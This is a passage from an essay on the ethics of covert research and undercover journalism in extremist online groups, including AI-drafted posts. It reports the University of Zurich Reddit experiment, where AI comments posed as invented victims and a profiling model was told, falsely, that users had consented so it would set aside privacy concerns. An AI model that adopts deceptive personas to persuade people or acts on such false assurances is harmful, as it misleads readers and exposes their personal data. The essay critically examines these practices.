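He had a point about the regulars, who had chosen to read such posts every day. But his argument depends on the bots adding little, and a tenth of a day's posts is a lot. He hadn't measured any effect on readers, so he couldn't rule out harm any more than his critics could prove it. The critics' distinction is also useful in practice. An analyst who wants to know how a movement's members might react to a news event can run a model on her own computer and read the output without any member seeing it.

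### Two cases from before AI

Covert observers had trouble with their own influence on groups long before chatbots existed. In 1954 the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers into a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who believed that beings from space were sending her messages. She had predicted a great flood on 21 December. The group was not politically extremist, but the observers had to sound like believers, as an infiltrator in a neo-Nazi chat does.

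Some of the infiltrators invented psychic experiences to explain why they had come. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the researchers admitted that members took these stories, and the sudden arrival of so many interested strangers, as further signs that the message was true. Their main finding was that the most committed members tried harder to win converts after the prophecy failed. This became one of psychology's best-known illustrations of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

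In 2025 Thomas Kelly re-examined the case in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly accessible archival papers. He concluded that the group had been looking for converts well before the prophecy failed, and that it fell apart soon afterwards. He also found that the observers had interfered much more than the book disclosed. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the study.

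If Kelly is right, the researchers helped cause the behaviour they reported as a discovery about human nature. This is one scholar's reading of the archive, and others may contest it. But the original researchers conceded the weaker claim that the observers strengthened the group's beliefs.

Grant Bristow was a paid informer for Canada's intelligence service in the Heritage Front, a white-supremacist organisation founded in Toronto in 1989. He became one of the people closest to its leader. When the Toronto Sun exposed him in 1994, critics accused the service of helping to build the movement it was watching.

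The committee that reviewed the service's work concluded that Bristow had not been an agent provocateur. It was much less comfortable with his part in a harassment campaign in which members telephoned and intimidated anti-racist activists. His defenders argued that the campaign had kept members away from physical violence. That could be true, but the activists had not agreed to be harassed for that purpose.

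### Four possible harms

Infiltrators most readily report the harm of confirming members in their views. The German agent said that she did this, and Festinger and his colleagues described it in their book. The suitor on WhiteDate who praised "Ashlynn" for using a slur is a small example. These cases are good evidence that members welcome such messages, but they don't show how much more extreme anyone became, because no one has compared a group that had infiltrators with a similar group that had none. The effect would probably be larger in a small group, where a few false members make up a noticeable share of the people who agree with you.

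Outsiders could read GPT-4chan's posts, which were on a public board, but there is no evidence that the posts changed any of their minds. The harm to outsiders is an inference from the fact that text, including AI-written text, can persuade people. University of Zurich researchers who covertly tested AI comments on Reddit reported that the comments were persuasive, though on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. An infiltrator who writes only in a closed chat reaches fewer bystanders, though members can copy her words and post them elsewhere. Berlin's government hasn't said whether its 37 TikTok accounts publish anything, which would be useful to know because many of the platform's users are young.

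The cases of Bristow and Riecken are evidence that infiltrators can provoke acts, or at least help to bring them about. But both men were there in person for some time and had standing in their groups. A stranger's post in a chat has much less influence, and no one traced an act of violence to an infiltrator's post in any of the cases described here. The harm from text alone is therefore also inferred, though the inference is reasonable enough that Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg forbid their officers to steer a movement. The inference also suggests that an infiltrator's rank may matter more than how much she posts, so one instruction from an undercover moderator could do more damage than many posts by a bot with no standing.

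Contaminated data are the most certain of the four harms, because every infiltrator's post that someone collects and counts as a real member's is an error in the data. Anyone who downloaded the 4chan board during Kilcher's experiment collected thousands of such posts. If Kelly is right, the observers in Dorothy Martin's group contaminated their own study, and psychologists taught the result for decades.

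The German federal service said in 2022 that it has precautions against mistaking its own covert work for real extremism, and Lower Saxony gave a similar assurance. These precautions help the services, but journalists and academics have no list of the false accounts. When Alexander Nabert's team analysed neo-Nazi chats on Telegram, it could not have known whether some of the users worked for the state. A handful of officers would hardly alter the totals in a collection as large as his, but they could matter a great deal if a reporter quoted one especially shocking message that an officer had written.

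The amount of contamination in Germany is unknown and could be negligible. AI may make it worse, since one person with a chatbot can now produce more messages than a whole group of sincere members. A reporter can keep a copy of everything her account posts and leave it out of her own analysis, but anyone else studying the same chat will still count her as a neo-Nazi.

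## What do research-ethics rules let a covert researcher write?

Research-ethics codes permit covert research in exceptional cases, but they contain almost no guidance on what a researcher may write while undercover. They were written mostly with observers in mind. A researcher who wants to post in an extremist voice has to decide whether she may do so based on general rules about consent, deception and harm, and none of the codes discussed here covers posts drafted by an AI model. Most universities also require a committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) to approve research on people before it starts.

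### The norms that covert work strains

Informed consent means that people agree to take part in a study after learning what it is about, who is running and funding it, and what will happen to the results. People who don't know about a study can't agree to it. Covert participation also involves active deception, because a cover story misleads people about who they are talking to.

Even scholars who defend covert research tend to object to blatant lying. *Covert Research Ethics* describes a moderate camp that rejects it as a normal research method, but regards the fully informed research subject as closer to a myth than to real life. Open studies also leave a lot unexplained to their subjects. That defence works for a silent observer, who only withholds information, but not for a researcher with a cover story, who tells people something false.

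Researchers must also minimize harm, whether or not anyone has consented. In *Lurking with the Radical Right*, Antonia Vaughan says the main danger of internet research is identification, since anyone can paste a quotation into a search engine and find its author. That fairly describes the risk when a researcher only collects posts, but one who writes them can also strengthen members' beliefs or change what a group does, as earlier infiltrators have.

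The researcher's own safety is an argument for secrecy. Vaughan writes that asking the members of a far-right forum for consent effectively advertises who the researcher is, and she cites the media scholar Adrienne Massanari, who wants covert methods to become more normal in extremism research for this reason. *Risky Research* (Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), a safety guide from the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), covers harassment, damage to careers and threats to family, but leaves the risks to people under study to other guidelines. Safety justifies hiding one's identity, but it gives no reason to post, and an account that posts attracts more attention than one that stays silent.

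### When the codes permit an exception

The British Sociological Association's *Statement of Ethical Practice* (2017) addresses covert work most directly. It accepts that secretive groups may shut researchers out and that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. But it says sociologists should covertly observe people in non-public spaces, or experiment on them without their knowledge, "only where it is impossible to use other methods to obtain essential data". They should protect participants' anonymity and, ideally, ask for consent afterwards. Duties of trust and protection may carry less weight where the public interest requires it, particularly where someone is abusing power, but researchers should not discard them lightly.

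Many members of extremist forums have little power over anyone, so that last clause may not cover them, even though it might seem to fit neo-Nazis. Some members are children, and for research on children the association wants consent from both the child and a parent. A researcher in an anonymous chat can't know which members are adults.

US federal rules, known as the Common Rule, allow a review board to waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects, if the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and if the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. "Minimal risk" means roughly the risk of daily life or of a routine medical or psychological examination. If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers must also show that they could not practicably use anonymous data instead. Whenever appropriate,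 they must give the subjects more information afterwards.

These waiver conditions protect only the people under study. If an infiltrator's post made forum members more hostile to Jews, the conditions would not cover the Jews they harassed, who would not be research subjects. The British statement is broader, since sociologists who follow it also consider the consequences of their work for "other interested parties." The difference matters for extremist text because the people most at risk from it are often not in the chat.

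AoIR's guidelines, last revised in 2019 according to its *Ethics* page, consist largely of questions for researchers to ask themselves case by case. They set no fixed conditions and allow for more than one defensible answer. UKRI, the British research funder, takes a similar approach. Its *Internet-mediated research* lists "when deception or covert observation is justifiable" among the dilemmas of online work, but the list neither permits nor bans these practices.

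Terrorism researchers have tried to make ethics reviewers more consistent. Morrison, Silke and Bont, in *The development of the Framework for Research Ethics in Terrorism Studies (FRETS)*, offer committee chairs and reviewers yes/no questions to answer before they complete a review. The topics include participants' rights and vulnerability, informed consent, confidentiality, the researcher's own safety, and data. This should help a committee that has never seen a terrorism proposal and is likely to be alarmed by one. But a covert researcher will answer "no" if asked whether participants have consented, and the committee must then judge whether her reasons are good enough.

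### From lurking to posting ideology

Lurking is the easiest to justify, at least in open channels. *Ethics Guidelines and Collated Resources for Digital Research*, by Davies, Halford and colleagues, quotes British psychologists' guidelines that allow observation without consent where people would "reasonably expect to be observed by strangers". The Common Rule exempts much observation of public behaviour from full review. Deciding what counts as public is difficult. A sociologist who studied the QAnon conspiracy movement proposes in *Digital ethnography (2023)* that the harder a space is to enter, the more private it is and the higher the researcher's standards should be. On this view, a researcher should always make her presence known in groups of fewer than 50 people.

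That proposal is a problem for researchers who want to study vetted groups. Vetting makes these groups worth studying but also marks them as private, and a researcher may have to lie to the moderators before reading any messages. But members of a supposedly private channel with thousands of subscribers can hardly expect that no stranger is reading.

Under the Common Rule, a covert researcher who replies to a forum member is interacting with him. If she gathers information about a living person this way, he is a human subject, even if the forum is open to all. American survey researchers' guidelines, as Davies and colleagues summarise them, require informed consent wherever researchers and participants interact directly, including in private spaces. *Digital ethnography* notes that the guidelines don't define direct interaction. A returned greeting and a long private conversation might both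 qualify.

None of these rules distinguishes replies by content. "Good morning", "I'd rather not say" and "I agree, they should all be deported" all count as interactions without consent, but a researcher trying to stay in a chat mostly needs to know which of them she may write. The codes' general duty to avoid predictable harm does separate them, since only the last endorses anything, but the researcher and her ethics committee still have to decide how much harm one sentence of agreement can do.

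Starting a topic gives the researcher influence over the data. If she asks members how they came to the movement, she is in effect interviewing them without consent. If she posts a provocative news story to see how they react, she is closer to running an experiment. The Common Rule treats manipulating a subject or his surroundings for research purposes as an intervention, and the British Sociological Association applies its "impossible to use other methods" test to experimental manipulation. The rules again leave open where an innocent question becomes manipulation. A question can also be useful without containing any ideology, like the one about love letters on WhiteDate.

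The codes neither permit posting extremist ideology nor ban it by name, but a researcher would struggle to meet their general conditions. She would have to show that a post written to sound like sincere hatred poses only minimal risk to readers who may be young or unstable, and that she could not get her data without it. A short answer to a vetting question might pass if only one moderator will see it. An essay addressed to the whole forum probably would not, and the risk of harm alone would rule out a recruitment appeal or a call to attack someone.

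The codes barely address generative AI. The British statement dates from 2017, AoIR's guidelines from 2019 and the terrorism framework from 2021, all before ChatGPT. AoIR's guidelines have a companion text on AI and machine learning, but it mainly concerns models that analyse people's data. Zimmer, Hård af Segerstad and colleagues (2024) named generative AI as a new challenge when they announced an AoIR ethics workshop, and *Does generative AI mean the end for online ethnography? (2026)* discusses the related problem that chatbots and manufactured text now fill the places ethnographers study. The existing rules still apply to a post whether a person or a model drafted it, so the researcher still has a duty to avoid harm. But they don't cover how to supervise a system that can write hundreds of posts a day.

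### How far-right researchers work in practice

Vaughan reports that covert research on the radical right online is very widespread, using "covert" to mean that researchers use people's posts without their consent. Her own doctoral project, which was covert in this sense, studied how users on Reddit and YouTube build and spread far-right narratives. She posted nothing and used only posts that anyone could read, but she still obtained ethics approval, registered the work under Prevent (the British programme meant to stop people being drawn into terrorism), and arranged a secure computing environment with her university's IT staff. She also paraphrased ordinary users' comments so that a search engine would not lead to them.

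For a later report, *Researching the Far Right Safely in Academia* (2025), Vaughan interviewed 21 researchers of the far right and the manosphere, a loose network of misogynist online communities, focusing on people early in their careers. They knew the work was risky, but often learned what the risks were only when they or their colleagues were harmed. Vaughan assesses researchers, their managers and their universities on how much they know about the risks and how actively they deal with them. Managers were often willing to help but did not know how. Universities often knew little, and while some were willing to help, many treated safety as the individual researcher's problem.

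Vaughan, drawing on earlier work by Ashley Mattheis and Ashton Kingdon, attributes part of this to ethics procedures that treat participants as the vulnerable party and overlook the researcher. Twenty-one interviews can't establish how common this is. In *Catch 22*, Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues (2025) used 39 interviews about researchers' dealings with ethics committees. They describe trolling, the publication of private details, and trauma from terrorist content, and likewise call for more emphasis on researchers' welfare.

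Ethics committees can be cautious about activities much milder than posting. *Studying Far-Right Agitation Online in Spite of Obstructive Platforms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Ofra Klein said that ethics boards may be reluctant to approve automated data collection that breaks a platform's terms, and that some worry about recording how many followers a known far-right figure has. A committee that hesitates over follower counts will probably not approve a racist post. It may also struggle to judge a milder one, because someone who doesn't know a forum can't easily tell whether a proposed reply is an empty joke or an endorsement of a mass murderer.

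Researchers can use leaked data to read closed groups without joining them. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, describe how an Australian university approved their use of hacked data from platforms linked to far-right violent extremists. The national rules let a committee waive consent if a project meets nine criteria, but they have no provision for hacked data, and the researchers found the criteria hard to apply to it. They relied instead on a six-part framework by the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, and want the Association of Internet Researchers to adopt it. Hacked data can also endanger the people it exposes. After hackers released the user list of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, the exposure led to broken marriages, imprisonment and suicide.

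Researchers who use leaked messages add no propaganda to the forum. A usable leak also weakens the case for posting, since it makes it harder for a researcher to claim that other methods are impossible. She could still argue that old messages don't show how the group treats a newcomer today.

Researchers can also be honest about who they are. The QAnon researcher joined mostly anonymous groups, all with at least 10,000 members, under a real name and with real photographs, told people about the study, and gave sincere opinions in comments. About half of the QAnon groups the researcher joined on one platform, MeWe, had an entry questionnaire. To enter one private far-right group, the researcher answered that they did not support Donald Trump, and the administrators let them in anyway. Researchers shouldn't expect the same from a cell planning an attack, but the case shows that they can sometimes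 pass vetting without lying and should perhaps try the truth first.

### Julia Ebner and her critics

Over about two years, Julia Ebner used five invented identities to enter far-right and Islamist networks, largely in her spare time while she worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. As "Jennifer Mayer", an Austrian philosophy student, she met a recruiter for Generation Identity, a European white-nationalist movement, in Vienna in October 2017. She spent several months building credible accounts and a couple of weeks messaging to get that meeting. The recruiter told her about plans to recruit in schools and public baths and to launch an app for what he called the silent majority.

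She told TIME that one group had thrown out her first profile and that she found it stressful to remember what each identity had said. Sometimes she wanted to tell members that a racist joke wasn't funny, or to persuade younger ones to leave, but her role prevented it.

Richard McNeil-Willson, in *The Murky World of ‘Extremism’ Research*, objects to the image of the researcher as a hero who deceives bad people to obtain secret knowledge. He has spent years openly interviewing people in groups that others call extremist. He argues on principle that protections for research subjects exist because scientists once decided that some people didn't deserve them, and that researchers who drop these protections for people with repellent views make themselves the judges of who deserves ethical treatment.

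He also has practical arguments. When two of his interviewees gave conflicting timelines, he went back to both, established what had happened, and learned why they had misremembered it. An infiltrator risks exposure by asking too many follow-up questions, and usually can't ask any after leaving. Groups that discover a deception may refuse to talk to the next researcher. Someone who expects excitement may also miss what is important in the dull parts.

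The best defence of Ebner is that she wanted to know how recruiters win people over, which she couldn't have seen as an interviewer. A recruiter does not try to recruit a known academic. He might describe his methods to one, but he would have every reason to make them sound respectable. What she learned about schools was also clearly useful to the people responsible for children. The British Sociological Association's exception for closed and secretive groups seems to fit her research rather well, but McNeil-Willson regards deception as almost entirely off-limits for academics.

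He is less strict about others, accepting that journalists and groups such as HOPE not hate do important undercover work. He considers this work credible because it grew out of anti-racism. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that ethics must apply equally to everyone, because undercover activists deceive neo-Nazis just as think-tank researchers do. His point about verification is harder to answer, because readers usually have to trust an infiltrator's memory and notes.

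The dispute is mostly about whether researchers should enter extremist groups under a false identity at all. Someone could accept Ebner's reasons for entering without accepting everything she might have to write. Her remark about younger members is more troubling. Writing messages that make a teenager feel welcome is worse than staying silent while he is drawn in, which is already a serious choice.

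### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The most prominent case of researchers posting AI-written text under invented identities took place on r/changemyview, a non-extremist Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers, who remained anonymous, posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The forum's rules ban bots and require users to disclose AI-generated text.

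The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Their announcement listed some of the people the AI had pretended to be, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of AI comment. Some responded only to the post, and 17% of these won a delta. Others were tailored to the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history, and 18% of these won a delta. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas, and these did worst, at 9%. The researchers put these rates at three to six times the human baseline, and reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI. The draft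 was never peer reviewed, so the figures should be treated with caution.

The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024. The university later said that the committee had called this part of the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers didn't follow all of it. The moderators also complained that the approved plan was to use arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

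In their instructions to the AI model that guessed users' personal characteristics, the researchers falsely claimed that those users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The model had no way of checking this claim.

The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to block publication. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that future reviews would be stricter and include contact with the communities concerned. But the chair also considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The committee had no power to suppress them in any case. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment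 morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

The researchers argued that nobody could test AI persuasion realistically on people who knew about the test, that a researcher had read every comment before it was posted, and that malicious actors could already use the same tools for much worse. The first point has some force, because people who know they are judging an AI may well judge it differently, and a downloaded archive can't show whether a new comment changes the original poster's mind. But this justifies only concealing the experiment, not the false biographies. An argument about sexual violence can be persuasive without its writer claiming to be a victim, and a reader who changes his mind out of respect for a supposed victim has been misled about his reason for doing so.

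### What carries over to extremist forums

The most useful lesson for an infiltrator is that human review can fail. Researchers read every comment and still posted one from an invented rape victim, evidently because they didn't count such a claim as a harm. A reporter or academic who checks an AI model's drafts will likewise catch only what she has decided beforehand to look for. She may also change her plan partway through, as the researchers did. The temptation is greater undercover, because a moderator may demand something new with an hour's notice when the ethics committee won't meet for another month.

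The stricter procedure that the University of Zurich promised would not work in a neo-Nazi chat, because asking the moderators first would end the study and possibly endanger the researcher. Telling members afterwards would also be much riskier than it was on Reddit, where the worst reaction was anger and a complaint. An ethics committee would have to decide whether it can drop the requirement to tell members or replace it, perhaps with a published account that identifies no one.

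The persuasion figures don't transfer directly either, because changing one's mind about a policy is very different from joining a violent movement, and an infiltrator usually doesn't want to persuade anybody. But if her posts did persuade someone, the result would be worse, because he would become more committed to an extremist view, while most of the Zurich comments would only have changed an ordinary opinion.

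### What an ethics application would have to answer

An application for AI-assisted covert participation should begin by explaining why the researcher needs to post at all. She would have to show that she can't answer her question through silent observation, leaked data or interviews with former members, and that she has considered approaching the group openly. If the forum expels silent accounts, she has a reason to post something, but that doesn't by itself justify posting ideology. If she asks only to "participate as needed", the committee can't judge the most important part of the application, which is what she would post.

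She could instead state the most extreme message she is prepared to send. On the scale from the first section, a committee might accept a biography and small talk, allow brief signals of agreement only in private replies to a moderator, and rule out original ideology and recruitment. The plan should also include when she will leave. It's better to decide this beforehand because if a moderator demands an essay on race, she will be under pressure and may have worked on the project for months. Someone who knows the forum but has no stake in the project could review the limits, since the committee probably can't judge the slang.

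Using an AI model raises questions that wouldn't come up if the researcher wrote the messages herself. These include which model it is, whether it runs on the university's computers or a company's, and whether it can send messages or only draft them. If she pastes a private chat into a commercial service to get a reply, she shares the words of people who never agreed even to her reading them. A named person should check each message against written criteria before it goes out, and the project should keep every prompt, draft and final post. The prompts should be truthful about who has consented.

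The committee would also want to know who could be hurt, including people outside the chat whom the group targets, and what she will do if a member turns out to be a child or someone announces an attack. It should ask about her own welfare and that of any student or assistant who will read the material with her. After the study, she needs a way to keep her posts out of her data and, if possible, to tell other researchers which account was false without exposing anyone to reprisals. She has to go back to the committee before sending any kind of message it hasn't approved, even if the moderator won't wait that long for her answer.

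## What do the rules of journalism let an undercover reporter write?

A reporter who wants to join a closed chat under a false name usually asks her editor rather than an ethics committee. The editor may answer within the hour, and a regulator or press council may review the decision later if someone complains. Press codes in Britain, Germany and the United States allow deception only when there is a strong public interest. They are fairly clear about when a reporter may pose as someone else, but they give much less guidance on what she may write while doing so.

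### What an editor has to establish first

The British rules are the most detailed. *The Code in full* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2025) sets out the code enforced by the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates many British newspapers and magazines. Under Clause 10, reporters may generally misrepresent themselves only if it serves the public interest and they have no other way to get the material. The public interest includes exposing crime and contributing to public debate, so an investigation of neo-Nazi recruiters would easily qualify. The editor must also have reasonably believed that the deception was proportionate, and must be able to explain how they reached that decision at the time.

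*The Editors' Codebook* (2026), the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's non-binding guide to IPSO's rulings, adds that before they start, editors need credible evidence covering everyone they plan to investigate. It rules out "fishing expeditions" and advises editors to keep a record of their reasons. Getting a good story does not excuse a bad decision to investigate, and a newspaper can break the code even if it publishes nothing.

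Prior evidence is hard to get when a group keeps its conversations private. An editor might rely on a leak, a former member or the group's public posts. But knowing that neo-Nazis use a certain app probably wouldn't justify joining thirty chats to see what turns up.

The Sun sent a reporter undercover to a training day at a charity call centre after the suicide of an elderly woman who had received many requests for donations. The head of features had first discussed the idea with the editor, the managing editor and the head of the legal department, among others. Senior staff met again the day before publication to weigh the deception against what the reporter had found. She had uncovered no illegal conduct, but IPSO still rejected the company's complaint. Clause 10 does not require so many meetings, but they let an editor show that the paper considered the alternatives.

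IPSO also treats deception as a matter of degree. When a reporter posed as an ordinary customer in a shop that sold cannabis flowers, it judged the level of deception very low, partly because she had not constructed a false identity. A sock-puppet account with a cover story involves much more deception, so it needs a much better reason.

In Germany, the Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025) allows covert research in individual cases if it yields information of particular public interest that reporters could not get any other way. The guideline does not require prior evidence, an editor's approval or a written record. However, a separate guideline calls for special restraint with children, teenagers and people in emotional crisis, and bars reporters from deliberately exploiting their situation to get information. This restriction could matter a great deal in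 a chat with many lonely young men.

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, covers undercover methods in one sentence of its code, which tells journalists to avoid them "unless traditional, open methods will not yield information vital to the public". "Vital" sets a higher bar for the story's importance than the British "contributing to a matter of public debate", but the American code is voluntary. The British rules also require more preparation.

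British broadcasters answer to a different regulator, Ofcom, which also considers whether they had evidence before filming secretly. Oxford University Press, in additional material for a media law textbook, describes a complaint about the BBC consumer programme Watchdog, which had secretly filmed patrols from the RAC, a breakdown service. Ofcom found the filming acceptable because the programme already had prima facie evidence of a story in the public interest and reasonable grounds to expect that filming would produce more evidence. A former BBC investigative reporter told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that they had needed legal approval at various stages of a story and sometimes found it an unnecessary hindrance.

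Many people who infiltrate extremist groups work outside these systems. Activists and campaign groups have no press regulator, and some independent journalists doubt that the old codes apply to them. Liz Kelly Nelson, who runs an organisation for independent journalists, told CJR that she grew up with codes based largely on SPJ's but wasn't sure how relevant SPJ's code still was.

### The norm against provocation

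Reporters are supposed to find out what people do without acting as agents provocateurs, who encourage the conduct they are there to observe. The Codebook's chapter on subterfuge doesn't explicitly forbid such encouragement, but its other tests have much the same effect. If an editor needs evidence before the deception begins, the story has to concern something people were probably doing already. A reporter who talks a man into a racist remark and then presents it as his ordinary opinion also misleads readers, which the accuracy clause forbids.

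Watchdog came close to this line without obviously crossing it. Its team took car batteries that had passed industry tests, deliberately drained them, and called out RAC patrols. In eight cases the patrol said the battery needed replacing. The BBC created the situation, but the patrols decided what to tell the customer. The film would have been much weaker evidence if the supposed customer had first suggested that the battery needed replacing.

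In the closest British precedent for an undercover chat, the reporter Alex Wickham posed on Twitter in 2014 as "Sophie Wittams", a young Conservative public relations worker, and, according to Press Gazette, exchanged explicit photographs with Brooks Newmark, a government minister. Newmark resigned. IPSO examined the creation of the account and the private messages as separate stages. It found the deception justified throughout, as proportionate first to the initial evidence and then to Newmark's escalating behaviour.

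On this reasoning, a reporter may go further if the other person escalates first. The ruling is weaker as a precedent because Newmark refused to give evidence and Wickham's sources remained anonymous even to IPSO. It also applies poorly to extremist groups. Wickham's messages went to one man, the subject of the story. If a reporter matches the growing hatred in a group chat, every member reads what she writes, and the people they hate may be harmed as a result.

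The British clause on discrimination covers prejudicial references to individuals but not generalised remarks about groups, so it wouldn't cover a message abusing Muslims as a whole. It might cover a message abusing a named Muslim, and it has no public-interest exception. But the cases in the Codebook concern published articles, and it's unclear whether IPSO would apply the clause to a message sent undercover.

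### Answering, steering and supplying an argument

Suppose a moderator asks the reporter what she thinks of a new asylum hostel in her town. She could say she has seen the news and hasn't made up her mind. This is a lie about who she is, but it answers someone else's question and does little to change the conversation.

She could also ask whether anyone means to do something about the hostel, but that would raise the possibility of action with members who may only have been complaining. Asking what others think of the hostel would steer them much less, because they could answer however they liked. The question about love letters on WhiteDate worked because it was open in this way, even though the reporter chose the subject.

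One way to check for provocation is to remove the reporter's messages from the log and see whether the rest still supports the story. If a member proposes an attack and only the reporter had mentioned violence before then, she has a serious problem. If members had discussed attacks for weeks before she arrived, her question about the date matters less to the story, although it could still encourage them.

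Suppose she answers the moderator with three paragraphs on why the hostel proves the movement right. She hasn't provoked him, because he asked for her opinion, and the story might hold up without her answer. But she has given the group an argument it may not have had before, and any member can repeat it elsewhere. The norm against provocation mainly protects the people a reporter is investigating, and does little for the readers she might persuade or the asylum seekers in the hostel.

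An editor therefore needs a second limit, on what the reporter may add to the group. Alexander Nabert's team agreed to post nothing racist or illegal. Such a rule is easy to state in advance and check afterwards, but a clever writer could follow it and still make a polite, lawful case for an extremist movement.

### Harry Shukman's year as "Chris"

Harry Shukman, a British journalist, spent a year undercover in nine far-right groups for the anti-fascist organisation HOPE not hate, finishing in the summer of 2024. He describes the work in The New World's *I spent a year infiltrating right wing extremist groups*. He mostly met members in person, so his experience is a better guide to conversation than to posting online.

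The reporter spent three or four hours preparing for each hour undercover. He and his handler, the HOPE not hate researcher Patrik Hermansson, rehearsed dialogue and tried to anticipate difficult questions about who he was or why he wanted to know something. They decided that his persona, Chris, should be dependable, affable and above all normal. Chris worked as a strategy consultant in "support function optimisation", which was so dull that hardly anyone asked a second question about it.

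Shukman's rehearsal did not cover everything. He was infiltrating a small white-nationalist group for HOPE not hate, and on his first day its leader told him he had better not be doing exactly that. The leader then laughed and pretended to talk into a hidden microphone, and Shukman joined in. He recalls in Big Issue that he once began typing his real name into a pub's ordering app in full view of a table that included a racist influencer.

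Shukman describes one clear limit on what he would say. He avoided "fed-posting", a far-right term for heavy-handed investigators saying especially racist things online in the hope that others will admit to crimes. Fed-posting could have exposed him, and he also had an ethical objection to trapping anyone into saying something they wouldn't ordinarily discuss. Unethical provocation will often be risky too, because members are on the lookout for provocateurs.

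Shukman accepted that fitting in could mean joining a conversation about Jews controlling world politics, doing the washing-up in a house full of Holocaust deniers, or canvassing for votes with an extremist party. In a hostile review of his book *Year of the Rat*, Cottee (2025) quotes Shukman's description of his undercover persona, Chris, as "concerned about demographic replacement", which is a short statement of far-right belief. Canvassing seems worse than saying this to an activist who already believes it, because it puts the party's case to voters. A rule against provocation wouldn't stop him from canvassing. Shukman felt "complicit" and "grubby" about taking part in the groups' activism.

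The persona also changed to suit the target. When nobody at the Human Diversity Foundation, a group promoting race science, wanted to talk to a dull consultant, a large inheritance was added to Chris's story. In *Year of the Rat*, a newsletter interview with Shukman, Luigi says that this opened doors and helped Shukman identify the wealthy American technology entrepreneur who was secretly funding the group. People looking for money may exaggerate their plans to impress a rich listener. But the foundation was already courting wealthy young men, so Chris gave it the kind of opportunity it was seeking. Shukman could also check the funder's identity independently of what anyone told Chris.

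Cottee, a fellow at the Danube Institute, a conservative think tank in Budapest, argues that Shukman lied for no discernible benefit. He says the groups are tiny and open about their racism, and that the deception will make extremists less willing to trust genuine researchers. Shukman answers that activists present themselves as moderates to the press and reveal their intentions only among friends.

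Both have a point, and it depends on the group. Open methods tend to miss facts like the hidden funder. It is harder to justify recording racist talk in the back room of a pub, among members of a discussion network of some 2,000 people worldwide, if they would have said much the same in public. The British tests would require a separate decision about each group. Shukman also wanted to disrupt the groups' operations, which is a campaigner's aim, and to find out what kind of people join. An IPSO-regulated editor might worry that the second aim was too close to a fishing expedition.

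### What a chatbot does to an editor's approval

An AI model could do part of Hermansson's job by playing a suspicious activist while the reporter practises her answers, and none of that text would reach the group. If she asks the model to write her messages to the group, the existing rules on deception still apply to them. Clause 10 covers subterfuge "by agents or intermediaries", and in the Codebook's cases an editor remains responsible for what a freelance did. It is hard to see why software that the newspaper set up itself should be treated differently. Under the same Codebook rule, a British editor who published the findings of an activist's bots, as Die Zeit did with Martha Root's, would have to consider how the activist had obtained them.

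The German code mentions AI in its preamble, which makes those who adopt the code responsible for all editorial contributions, including artificially generated ones. A message in a neo-Nazi chat isn't an editorial contribution in the usual sense, so the preamble may not cover it, but the ban on unfair research methods would. SPJ is still revising its 2014 code, a process AP's *For a Century, Journalists Have Had a Voluntary Ethics Code* (2026) calls a reboot for the AI era. The committee hopes to send proposals to SPJ's board by the end of 2026, and members would then vote on any that the board approves, according to Phoenix SPJ's *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics* (2025). A newsroom's own AI policy may set further limits, such as on pasting confidential material into a commercial chatbot, so the reporter should check it before she begins.

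If the model only drafts messages, an editor can read each one in the context of the conversation and decide whether it answers, steers or argues. If a chatbot replies on its own, the editor approves only its instructions. A bot told to avoid slurs might still politely praise a man's plan to drive his neighbours out, and the editor would have approved neither that reply nor the conversation that led to it.

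IPSO's reasoning in the Newmark case depends on someone noticing when a conversation has become more serious and deciding whether to continue. The Codebook asks editors to record why they made a decision. A chatbot can keep a complete log of what it wrote, but if it sends a reply without supervision, there is no editor's decision to record.

German journalists had a similar argument about outsourcing research to people. At a Deutscher Presserat discussion, the journalist Hans Leyendecker warned that a newsroom may not know the people it uses, or whether they keep to ethical principles. Another participant, Andreas Petzold, thought newsrooms should never outsource especially sensitive research. A newsroom can test a chatbot more thoroughly than a freelancer, by running hundreds of trial conversations before any real one, but it still can't foresee everything a member will say.

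An editor could let a bot handle small talk and pass the conversation to a person when someone asks about its beliefs, mentions violence or appears to be a child. The last of these may be the hardest to detect. In the neo-Nazi chat that Nabert's team studied, a bot might have talked to one of the youngest members for weeks before anyone at the newspaper realised how old he was. The British code bars reporters from interviewing children under 16 about their welfare without the consent of a parent or similarly responsible adult, and only an exceptional public interest can justify overriding a child's interests.

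## Is it legal to post extremist text for research or reporting?

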